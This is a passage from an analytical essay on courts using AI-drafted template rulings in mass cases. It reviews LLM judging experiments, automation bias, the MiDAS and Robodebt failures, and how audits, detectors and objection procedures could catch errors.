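In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. The case was an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that killed civilians, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges got a precedent that required this proof, and the others got one that didn't. The defendant was described either as a remorseful man who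 later worked for reconciliation or as an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The judges gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students had done the same in a later run of the original experiment.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then tested GPT-5 on something closer to routine work. A passenger suffers injuries worth $750,000 in a car crash. Kansas law caps the award at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the crash happened, while a South Dakota court must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where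 both people lived. In the original study, 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide the case. GPT-5 decided each of its eight versions 25 times.

| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The 52 per cent figure understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, and suspect that some judges used its vagueness to spare a badly injured woman the cap. The Wyoming rule doesn't leave room for that, and is much more like the settled law behind a template ruling. Averaged over the four Wyoming versions, the judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time, still well below GPT-5, although judges normally have clerks and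 more than 50 minutes.

GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always preferred the law of the state where the parties lived. Its score doesn't show this pattern, which matters more for mass cases than the ranking does because every Wyoming litigant would have got the wrong answer. The judges' mistakes were spread over most versions of the case, so a Wyoming litigant would usually have got the right answer from them.

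A perfect score in this experiment also doesn't mean that GPT-5 makes no mistakes. The 200 runs used only eight versions of one case. Even zero errors in 200 independent cases would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 150 wrong rulings in 10,000. The materials were also unusually clean. An earlier judge had found the facts, each side had filed a well-organised memorandum, and the pack contained every authority that either side cited. GPT-5 didn't have to notice that a runway log was missing or that a scanned date was illegible.

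Courts may not use the best model either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 20 model set-ups as judges, predicts that developers of legal decision tools will prefer models they can run themselves, for security reasons, even though closed models typically do better on standard tests. A court could run the two Llama models in the table on its own servers.

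### Files from a real court

Debt collection in Los Angeles is a better test, because the files are real and the cases are repetitive. Each year the county's Superior Court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases to review. Only 6 per cent of the people sued respond. A company that has bought old debts must still meet a list of legal requirements, such as proving the date of the last payment with a sworn declaration. The average file has about 55 pages, some scanned.

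Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well people had handled default judgments without AI by auditing 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, for example because the claim was too old. In 10 per cent the court should have awarded less, and in 32 per cent it should have made the company correct its papers first. The error rate of automated template rulings should be compared with human error rates like these.

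The team then built an assistant that checks a file against seven requirements and links each answer to the passage it relies on. On its own, the assistant was right 87 per cent of the time about the last payment and the time limit, and 98 per cent of the time about the sworn declaration. Its accuracy on the other five requirements fell in between. It ran on GPT-4.1, the same model that failed every Wyoming case, so using a checklist and making the model quote the file can probably compensate for many of its weaknesses.

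But a ruling depends on all the requirements. If the assistant's mistakes were independent, it would get all seven right in only about 59 per cent of files. The true figure is probably higher, since mistakes tend to cluster in the same messy files. Some mistakes will also be false alarms, which take up a reviewer's time but harm no one. Still, a system advertised as 93 per cent accurate per field makes at least one mistake in many files.

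### One flaw, thousands of rulings

Suppose 50 judges share 10,000 flight claims, and one of them misreads the rule on connecting flights. About 200 passengers get the wrong answer, and their lawyers can point to 49 colleagues who read the rule correctly. Suppose instead that the court uses one template, which has a one in 50 chance of containing the same misreading. The expected number of wrong rulings is again 200, but the court will most likely have none and might have 10,000. If the template is wrong, the lawyers will have no differing rulings from other judges to point to.

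In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that compared benefit claims with employers' records and issued fraud findings. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March appeared to have hidden income. The system sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and if it got no answer within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

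The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 85 per cent were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings that had involved a person, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the staff contributed, but their involvement didn't prevent frequent errors. Altogether, the agency had wrongly accused people of fraud about 44,000 times in 22 months.

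Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake from 2015 to November 2019. The government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by dividing their annual income from tax records by 26. This worked well for people with steady wages, but a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then nothing, and correctly claim benefits for the second half. The formula would wrongly show A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

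People noticed Robodebt's flaw early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept using the method for another 32 months. People who challenged their debts could win their own cases without helping anyone else with theirs.

Neither system used a language model, and both belonged to agencies. A court is more independent than a benefits office and usually hears from two opposing parties. But the same kind of error could easily occur in court. For example, a wrong figure for a car's expected life in Stuttgart's diesel formula would skew the result in every file in the same direction. The court could search for the affected rulings, but to correct them it would also have to be willing and able to reopen them.

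### Twenty people in ten thousand

A flawed template can harm everyone in a group. If the template is sound, it harms only the people whose cases it doesn't fit, so the error rate depends on how well the court detects those cases.

Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 files contain something new. A detector catches 90 per cent of these (180 files) and also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 ordinary files (490 files). Judges then read 670 files, and 20 people get a template that doesn't answer what they wrote. The table compares this with a more cautious detector and with no detector, assuming that a judge needs 10 minutes per file and decides it correctly.

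| Detector | Files for judges | People who get the wrong template | Judges' reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 670 | 20 | 112 hours |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 2,158 | 2 | 360 hours |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 hours |

Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here. The first detector sorts 94.9 per cent of the files correctly, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 98 per cent, because 98 per cent of the files are ordinary. A court that buys such a system should measure what share of the exceptions it catches in the court's own files, since results from a detector trained on flight claims are weak evidence of how well one would work on parking fines.

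For the court, 20 mistakes in 10,000 rulings is an error rate of 0.2 per cent, which few human judges could match. But the system ignored one in ten of the people who had something new to say. If those 20 people have something in common, such as handwritten arguments or poor German, the detector will probably miss the same kind of person next month.

The cautious detector prevents wrong rulings for 18 people but takes an extra 248 hours of judges' time, or about 14 hours per person. That is more than the 10 hours assumed earlier for a parking objection, but far less than the 1,000 hours for someone in prison.

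Only 180 of the judges' 670 flagged files contain anything new, so nearly three quarters of the warnings are false. After a few hundred false warnings, a judge may well start to ignore the flag.

### What a judge can check in a minute

A judge who signs every ruling could still catch the 20 mistakes. At one minute each, reviewing 10,000 rulings would take one judge 167 hours, or a little over a month in a working year of 1,600 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 833 hours, or about half a year. One minute is barely enough to read a two-page ruling, let alone compare it with the file, but the shorter review is tempting for a court with a backlog.

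Vos expects that a judge handed 1,000 prepared decisions will end up approving them, because software will assist judges in much less time than they need to check its output. Faster software makes this worse by producing more drafts for the same number of judges to check.

Even without AI, court staff who spend only a few minutes on a file can miss serious defects, as happened in Los Angeles. The court's research attorneys spend on average about four minutes on a debt file, or about four seconds per page for a 55-page file, and must verify more than a dozen statutory requirements in that time. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, all of which the court had granted, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have prevented any judgment. The law students who labelled the files for the audit took 14 minutes per file. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 files would take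 about 2,350 hours, or the working time of one and a half judges for a year.

The signing judge's task is harder still because wrong drafts are rare. After the first detector in the table has been applied, 9,330 drafts remain, and about one in 470 is wrong. A judge who approves 80 drafts at a sitting would meet a wrong one roughly every sixth sitting. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports a simulated baggage-screening experiment in which volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading rulings isn't the same as searching images, but if judges also missed 30 per cent, six of the 20 people would still get the wrong ruling. This estimate assumes that the judge reads each file properly.

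### Do people correct the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that didn't find the bias, experts did their usual kind of work. The survey suggests that much of the effect comes from participants who had no reason to check.

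That should reassure courts somewhat, since judges are experts with a duty to decide correctly. But a judge with many identical €250 claims may have some of the same incentives as the online workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by international experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

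The finding about effort is the more worrying one for template rulings. A judge can approve a draft with a click, but rejecting it means finding the right passage in the file, choosing or writing other text, and perhaps explaining the change to colleagues who approved the template. Agreeing with the system therefore takes much less effort than disagreeing, and the gap grows as the drafts get longer and more polished.

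A draft ruling could also trigger judges' own biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists anchoring among the biases that researchers have studied in jurors and professional judges. A risk score, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, could influence judges in a similar way. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail in some cases, chosen at random. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that the score didn't significantly improve the decisions.

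That result is weak evidence about draft rulings. A judge who is given a risk score still has to make the decision and can ignore the score without extra work. A draft ruling already contains the outcome and the reasons, so judges may find it harder to depart from.

The Los Angeles experiment is the closest to template rulings, though its participants were law students. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 of them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real debt files, with up to 10 minutes per file. These conditions were partly more generous than the court's own. Some students saw the assistant's recommendations and the others worked alone. Students with the assistant were right about each requirement 5.3 percentage points more often (a relative gain of 6.0 per cent) and worked about a quarter faster.

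They also corrected the machine. When the assistant was wrong, the students using it caught most of its mistakes, and on nearly every requirement the students and the assistant together did better than the assistant alone. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right, so there was some automation bias. The net effect varied with the kind of defect:

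| Defective files found | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment should be smaller | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| No judgment should be given | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Address of the debtor not proved | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Gap in the chain of owners of the debt | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

These numbers are too small to conclude much from any single row. The assistant helped most clearly with speed and with defects that required searching many pages for one fact. Tracing who owned the debt takes more reasoning, and half of the ownership defects went unnoticed with or without the assistant.

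The design probably explains much of the good result. The students had to mark each requirement as satisfied or not, so agreeing and disagreeing each took one click, and a link showed them the passage to check. A system that presents a finished ruling and an "approve" button has neither feature. The students also worked for only one afternoon or evening, were new to the task, and were more inclined to reject files than the court had been. Nobody knows yet whether an attorney who has seen the assistant be right 3,000 times would still open the links, but the team is planning a year-long study at the court that could show this.

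### Two sentences from the immigration board

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department office that reviews immigration judges' decisions, has already tried using standard text to review mass cases quickly. In 2002 it had a backlog of more than 56,000 cases. Attorney General John Ashcroft made review by one Board member the norm instead of three, cut the number of members, and greatly expanded a procedure called affirmance without opinion. Members who used it upheld the immigration judge's result in two fixed sentences and were not allowed to add reasons.

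Members could now agree with the immigration judge using two sentences that somebody else had written, while reversing the judge usually took a panel of three and an opinion. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney found in a 2003 study for the American Bar Association that the share of appeals decided in the immigrant's favour fell from about one in four to one in ten. The appeals are unlikely to have become so much weaker within months. Members may have been too generous before, but the change fits the experiment in which people corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took more effort.

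The backlog shrank, but much of the work moved to the federal courts of appeals, which received fewer than 2,000 challenges to Board decisions in 2001 and about 12,000 in 2005. Part of the increase came from the larger number of decisions, but the share that people challenged also rose, from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Some immigrants and their lawyers surely went to court because it delayed deportation. Others had received a two-sentence decision that gave them no reason to believe anyone had read their appeal.

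The courts disagreed about how bad the decisions were. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), the federal appeals court in Chicago noted that it had reversed the Board, wholly or partly, in 40 per cent of the 136 cases it had decided on the merits in the past year, compared with 18 per cent in other civil cases against the government. Other courts rarely intervened. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that the Chicago court sent back about 36 per cent of asylum cases and the court in Richmond, Virginia, about 2 per cent. The appeal results therefore don't show how often the Board was actually wrong, and a person whose hurried affirmance was wrong had a much better chance of correction in Chicago than in Richmond.

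It is fairly clear that rushed sign-off of template rulings moves work to a more expensive court when the losing side can appeal and has a lot at stake. Hardly anyone will appeal over a €250 claim, so there the same rushed sign-off would look like a success in the statistics.

### How often do judges change the drafts?

The most direct evidence on sign-off would be the share of AI drafts that judges change and what they change. California courts' tests of an AI tool could produce it. In February 2026 the Los Angeles court began testing Learned Hand under a contract worth about $314,000. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil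 cases. In Riverside County, seven attorneys have access under a $10,000 agreement, but they don't use it for tentative rulings.

As of late May, the company said it tested for accuracy and bias but had published no results. The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of a law clerk, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but didn't explain how it measures these qualities. A spokesperson said the court was testing on motions that judges had already decided. This is a sensible start because the court can compare the draft with the real ruling, but testing this way can't show whether a judge would have noticed a bad draft. The contract also allows tests on live cases, and both courts refused to say whether the parties know about the tool.

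Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company, says that judges don't have to trust the tool because they can check its sources. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that court systems in ten states use it, including the Michigan Supreme Court. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that a tentative ruling will sway judges before they have done their own analysis, and notes that a human clerk's draft can do this too. One of the court's judges told CalMatters that colleagues might take the AI's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. The students in the debt experiment didn't get stuck most of the time, but they were answering narrow questions about documents. A motion to exclude evidence from a criminal trial is much harder to check line by line.

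Two federal judges, in Mississippi and New Jersey, have issued rulings with serious factual errors that came from generative AI, which led to a Senate investigation. These two cases don't show how common such errors are. In both, lawyers spotted the errors after the ruling was issued, but in most Los Angeles debt cases the defendant has no lawyer and never reads the file, so a similar error could easily remain in the ruling permanently.

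The largest trial with real judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training on how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. In a district where about 20 per cent of judges, a typical share, had the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3 per cent more cases. The rate of appeals fell very slightly. In blind comparisons of each judge's rulings from before and after, a language model picked the later ruling as better 59 per cent of the time for the first group and 42 per cent for the third.

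This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the rulings were right. The court data end about nine months after the training, and it will be years before we know how many of the rulings higher courts reverse. The size of the effect is also a little surprising. If only the trained judges sped up, each of them must have resolved around 30 per cent more cases while making about five requests to the assistant per week. Perhaps they shared what they had learned with colleagues, or something else changed in those districts.

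Only about a fifth of the Pakistani judges' requests asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and the training made judges more likely to reach the decision themselves and use the AI to write it up. A drafting system that proposes the ruling first reverses that order. The trial therefore supports using AI as a writing aid for judges who have already read the file, but it is much weaker evidence about judges who start from a ruling the AI proposed.

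Neither the Pakistani trial nor the Californian trials have yet produced a figure for how many proposed outcomes judges reject. Once Los Angeles uses the tool on live cases, it could calculate this fairly easily by saving each draft and comparing it with the ruling the judge signs.

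## Which review safeguards would catch the errors?

A judge who signs prepared rulings will miss some errors, so a court needs other checks, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. For example, even a careful review of the template won't catch a wrong date in one file, and someone who reads that file carefully is unlikely to notice that the court's standard paragraph is out of date.

### Before the first ruling

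The best time to find a wrong paragraph is before the court uses it. Judges should approve a template only after a lead case has settled the legal question, and should list the facts the text relies on and the arguments it answers. If a file later turns up a fact or argument that isn't on the list, that case may be an exception. Approval won't catch an error if the parties argued the lead case badly, or if the judges who wrote the text share a misreading. A judge from another court who had no part in the drafting would be more likely to notice the misreading, and the review might take a day.

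The court should then run the system on files that judges have already decided, and look into every difference. This catches extraction errors and badly drawn groups while no party is waiting for the result. But old rulings can also be wrong. In the Los Angeles sample of 92 granted debt judgments, six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Judges should therefore decide some of the test files again without seeing the old ruling or the system's draft.

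A test should also score the facts, the group and the outcome separately, because a correct outcome can hide an error in an earlier step. Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions by AI under an agreement with the state of Utah, reported that its system and human clinicians had the same treatment plan in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases but the same leading diagnosis in only 81 per cent. Both figures come from the company's proposal in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). One treatment can suit several diagnoses, so the gap may be harmless in medicine. In court, a draft that reaches the right outcome from a wrong arrival time is a warning, because the same extraction error will lead to the wrong outcome in some later case where the minutes matter.

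Old files also contain too few exceptions to test whether the system detects them. If 2 per cent of files are exceptions, 500 old files contain about ten. A system that detects 90 per cent of exceptions would catch all ten about 35 per cent of the time, and would then look perfect. The court can create more exceptions for the test, for example by adding a sentence about a medical emergency to each of 300 ordinary parking files, varying the wording and sometimes placing it on the last page. This gives a much better estimate of how often the system misses such a sentence, but only for the kinds of exception that somebody thought to add.

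### When the case arrives

The person who files a case usually knows best what is unusual about it. The court should tell both sides that it plans to use a template, show them the facts it has extracted and the group it has chosen, and ask in plain words what is different about their case. Specific questions will probably find more errors than an empty comment box, but the court should also provide the box for anything the questions miss. A passenger who reads "Our records show that your flight landed 2 hours and 55 minutes late. Is this right?" can correct the figure without knowing why it matters.

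US constitutional law already requires similar safeguards against error in one setting. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a court had jailed a father, who had no lawyer, for not paying child support. The US Supreme Court held that the state didn't have to provide him with a lawyer but did need substitute safeguards, such as a form to find out whether he could afford to pay. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) want to extend this approach to the high-volume cases that now fill American civil courts. They think judges should actively draw out the relevant facts from people without lawyers, and courts should monitor their own systems for errors. They argue that additional formal opportunities to speak would achieve little, because millions of people can't use the ones they already have.

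In mass cases, a court can check whether a template ruling fits with little effort by asking each person one question about each fact that decides the case. The main burden is reading the answers, including those from people who have copied a description of an emergency from a website. This doesn't work for people who don't reply, or for facts that change without anyone mentioning them. No form would prompt a prisoner to write that the police have now interviewed every witness, so the court has to look that up itself.

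### Before the ruling goes out

The system should pass a file to a judge whenever it can't find a required fact, finds two values for it, or finds text that matches nothing on the template's list. Doctronic's agreement similarly requires its AI to refer a patient to a physician if the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient asks for one at any point. The AI also compares the photographed pill bottle with a separate prescription database, and refers the patient if the database has a newer prescription with a different dose.

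Courts could check claims against a second source. For example, a program could compare the arrival time in the claim with public flight data and flag any difference. A civil judge generally has to accept facts that both sides agree on, but a mismatch would be a good reason to ask them about it. This safeguard would miss an error the AI made with high confidence if no other source contradicted it. It also depends on a threshold for sending files to a judge, which a court with a backlog could relax without announcing it, so the court should publish what share of files reaches a judge.

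A second system could then check whether the draft leaves a point unanswered, a common error. Internal reviewers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals recorded the errors they found in benefits appeals under the newer of two procedures. Of these errors, 14 per cent were failures to address an issue and another 12 per cent were failures to address an argument for granting the claim, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), Government Accountability Office testimony to Congress.

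The checker should list every argument in the file, show where the draft answers each one, and highlight any left unanswered. The European Commission describes an AI Act exemption for such checkers on the assumption that a judge wrote the draft, so the exemption would hardly apply if one program checked another program's draft.

The bigger problem with a second program is that it may miss the same exceptions as the first. The detector described earlier left 20 people in 10,000 with a template that didn't answer what they wrote. A second detector that also catches 90 per cent of exceptions would reduce this to two, but only if the two detectors' misses are unrelated. If both fail on poor handwriting, the number stays close to 20. At the same false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the second detector would also send judges about 466 more ordinary files, which take 78 hours to read. Using a different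 model for the second program helps somewhat, and giving it a different task, such as listing arguments instead of sorting files, probably helps more.

The court can also test how well judges catch errors before signing. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see, to keep them alert and to measure how many they miss. A court could do the same by adding one draft with a known mistake to every 50 and removing it after the judge has approved or rejected it. If judges approve half of the planted mistakes, they probably catch no more than half of the real ones of that kind. Many judges would see this as an attack on their independence, and they would have a point if the justice ministry received the scores. They might accept it if only judges saw the results.

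### After the ruling

Some wrong rulings will still go out. The losing side should be able to ask for a human decision for free and without giving legal reasons, as with the provisional rulings described earlier. This catches mistakes that the earlier checks weren't designed to find, as long as the losing side notices them. It matters most where ordinary appeals aren't available. In Germany, for example, a flight claim of up to €600 is normally too small for an ordinary appeal unless the court gives permission.

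Enforcement should stop automatically while a request for a human decision is pending. A German debtor who objects to an enforcement order, the second stage of the payment-order procedure, has to ask the court separately to suspend enforcement and normally has to provide security, which is hard for someone whose account is already frozen. With an automatic pause, however, a company could request a human decision in every case just to pay later. Charging interest, or a fee that only frequent litigants pay when they lose again, would discourage this.

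Pausing enforcement doesn't help people whose requests the court has rejected, because the passenger is still unpaid and the prisoner is still in prison. They need the judge to decide by a deadline, perhaps within a few days for detention and a few weeks for a small sum.

### Do enough people object?

Most people sued over debts in the US don't respond. Marcus and colleagues cite studies from several jurisdictions in which roughly nine in ten debt defendants never answered the complaint, and report that about 70 per cent of debt cases end in a default judgment. Tenants facing eviction take part more often, presumably because they could lose their homes, but 40 to 50 per cent of them still don't appear or respond.

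As with payment orders, this silence doesn't show that people agree. Some can't work out the procedure without a lawyer, and false claims that court papers were delivered remain common in US debt cases.

A good chance of success does not make people much more likely to object. KFF, a US health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent of private Medicare insurers' refusals of treatment requests in 2023. The insurers at least partly reversed about 82 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the other refusals were right.

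None of these figures measures how often people would ask a judge to replace an automated ruling, because courts have issued so few of them in disputed cases. A passenger who has already sued once may be more willing to act again than a debtor who ignored a summons. But if only one person in ten asks for a judge, most mistakes will remain. For example, if 200 of 10,000 rulings are wrong and 10 per cent of people object, whether or not their ruling is wrong, judges reread 1,000 files and correct 20 rulings, leaving 180 uncorrected.

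If those 20 objections all concern connecting flights, they point to a fault in the template, and the court can look for the other 180 mistakes itself. Somebody therefore has to group the objections as carefully as the software grouped the claims. If the 200 mistakes have nothing in common, grouping won't help, and the court has to check rulings that nobody has complained about to find the rest.

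### How many rulings should the court audit?

In a sampling audit, a judge decides a randomly chosen file again in full. If a share *p* of all rulings is wrong and the judge audits *n* of them, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of rulings are wrong, auditing 299 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The table shows how quickly the number of audits needed rises as errors become rarer.

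| Rulings that are wrong | Chance that 299 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 99.8% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 45% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The last column is always close to three divided by the error rate. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" and mostly use it in the other direction. If an audit of *n* files finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The three comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A clean audit of 300 files suggests an error rate below about 1 per cent, which still allows for up to about 100 wrong rulings in 10,000.

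Auditing a sample of rulings takes less time than signing off on every one. Law students needed 14 minutes for a Los Angeles debt file. At that rate, 299 audits would take about 70 hours, while signing 10,000 rulings at one minute each would take about 167. The audits would also measure the court's error rate, whereas the signatures may mean little. But an audit corrects only the few wrong rulings in the sample, so it helps everyone else only if the court acts on the result.

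A random sample can also miss a high error rate in a small group of cases. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 files contain handwritten arguments, and the court gets 30 of those wrong. A general audit of 299 files will include about three handwritten ones and has a 41 per cent chance of finding none of the 30 mistakes. Even if it finds one, the overall error rate will look very low. If the judge instead draws nine files from the handwritten group, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 96 per cent.

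Nine files are enough to detect a very high error rate but not to show that a group is safe. If all nine are right, the group's true error rate could still be 28 per cent. Auditing every file is simplest for a group of 100 people. The court should audit every file, or take separate samples, for people without lawyers, people who used an interpreter and anyone else whose files look different from the ones the developers used. The court can find only the groups it thinks of, which is one more reason to look for patterns in the objections.

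Each month, the Board of Veterans' Appeals samples about 137 appeals under its old procedure and 164 under its new one, which gives a monthly margin of error of about five percentage points, according to Curda. That is adequate for an organisation whose reported accuracy is around 90 per cent, but far too wide to check whether a court is getting 99.8 per cent of its template rulings right.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises an error when looking at one.

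### Quality review that didn't reduce errors

The best evidence on whether such audits improve decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. For nearly 15 years it randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for quality review by a team of full-time attorneys. When the reviewers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and have fewer decisions overturned on appeal.

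The team reviewed a random selection of drafts, so any later difference, on average, between reviewed and unreviewed decisions could be attributed to the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this to evaluate the programme with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the decision. With this many cases, they could rule out having missed a sizeable benefit by chance.

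The researchers blame the way the Board used the results. It published the share of reviewed decisions without errors as its accuracy rate, which was 94 per cent in 2018, and cited it in annual reports and before Congress. Every error the reviewers flagged lowered this rate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the appeals court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of errors, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time.

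Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, so the three-quarters figure isn't the error rate for all decisions. A decision with poor reasons may also have the right result. But neither point explains the one-sixth figure, because the reviewers and the court looked at the same decisions. The reviewers applied a much more lenient standard. If they passed about 94 per cent of drafts, they gave the judges no corrections to make in those cases.

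David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the review office, said that the office wasted some of the Board's best attorneys on an "essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (quoted in Medical Xpress, *New research finds flaws in veterans*, 2019). Those attorneys could have worked on the causes of the errors instead.

Some of these problems remained in 2023. According to Curda, reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and could send feedback only if most of the team and its chief agreed. The judge could ignore that feedback. The Board didn't check whether judges had corrected the errors before veterans received the decisions. The appeals court was sending back about 80 per cent of the decisions that reached it, mostly because the Board had explained them inadequately, but the Board hadn't analysed why.

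If an auditor notices only one error in six, the figures in the table are far too optimistic. With 1 per cent of rulings wrong, auditing 299 of them would give only a 39 per cent chance of finding any error. A court should therefore have its auditors decide each file before they see the ruling, so that they can't just check whether it is defensible. The auditors shouldn't work for the people whose performance the audit measures. The court should also record what happened to every ruling the auditors disagreed with.

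The judge's freedom to ignore the reviewers is harder to deal with, because judicial independence requires that nobody in the court's administration be able to order a judge to change a ruling. The court could instead send the auditor's finding to the parties and let them ask another judge to decide.

### Publishing the error rate

Publishing an error rate pushes a court to improve, but also to define errors narrowly, as the veterans' board did. Outsiders need enough detail to tell which has happened. Utah expects each company in its medical AI pilots to publish quarterly reports with more than a single accuracy figure. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a report should compare the rate at which human reviewers disagree with the AI to a measured rate at which humans disagree with each other, and describe the disagreements.

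Courts would do well to compare the system with human judges. Suppose it disagrees with a judge in 3 per cent of flight claims. That isn't obviously worse than a human if two judges who decide the same claims separately also disagree in 3 per cent, but it is if they disagree in only 0.2 per cent. To measure this, the court would have to pay two judges to decide the same files, but a few hundred files would give a rough estimate. The court should publish the result for each group of cases, since a good average can hide the 30 wrong rulings among the handwritten files.

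Somebody should also be able to check how the accuracy rates are calculated. At the veterans' board, one official calculated them and nobody checked the work. The board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years the Government Accountability Office examined.

### Stopping when the law changes

An audit won't detect a change in the law if the auditor is also using the old law. The court needs a named judge who monitors higher-court rulings and can stop a template the same day. Giving every template an expiry date, for example six months after approval, would also help, so that it lapses unless a judge renews it.

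Similarly, Doctronic's agreement with Utah lets the state demand new terms if a change in the law affects whether part of the agreement is enforceable. If the parties can't agree on new terms, the agreement ends as of the day the change took effect. A court could apply the same rule to a template when a higher court's decision changes the law, and recheck every ruling issued from the template between that decision and the day somebody noticed it.

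It is harder to decide when to stop if a higher court has only agreed to consider the question. Waiting is safe but slow. In the diesel cases, a year passed between the Advocate General's opinion and the German ruling that settled what buyers could claim. But a court can hold back only the rulings that would be wrong if the law changed, which in Stuttgart were the dismissals, and keep deciding cases that would come out the same either way.

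### Reopening every affected ruling

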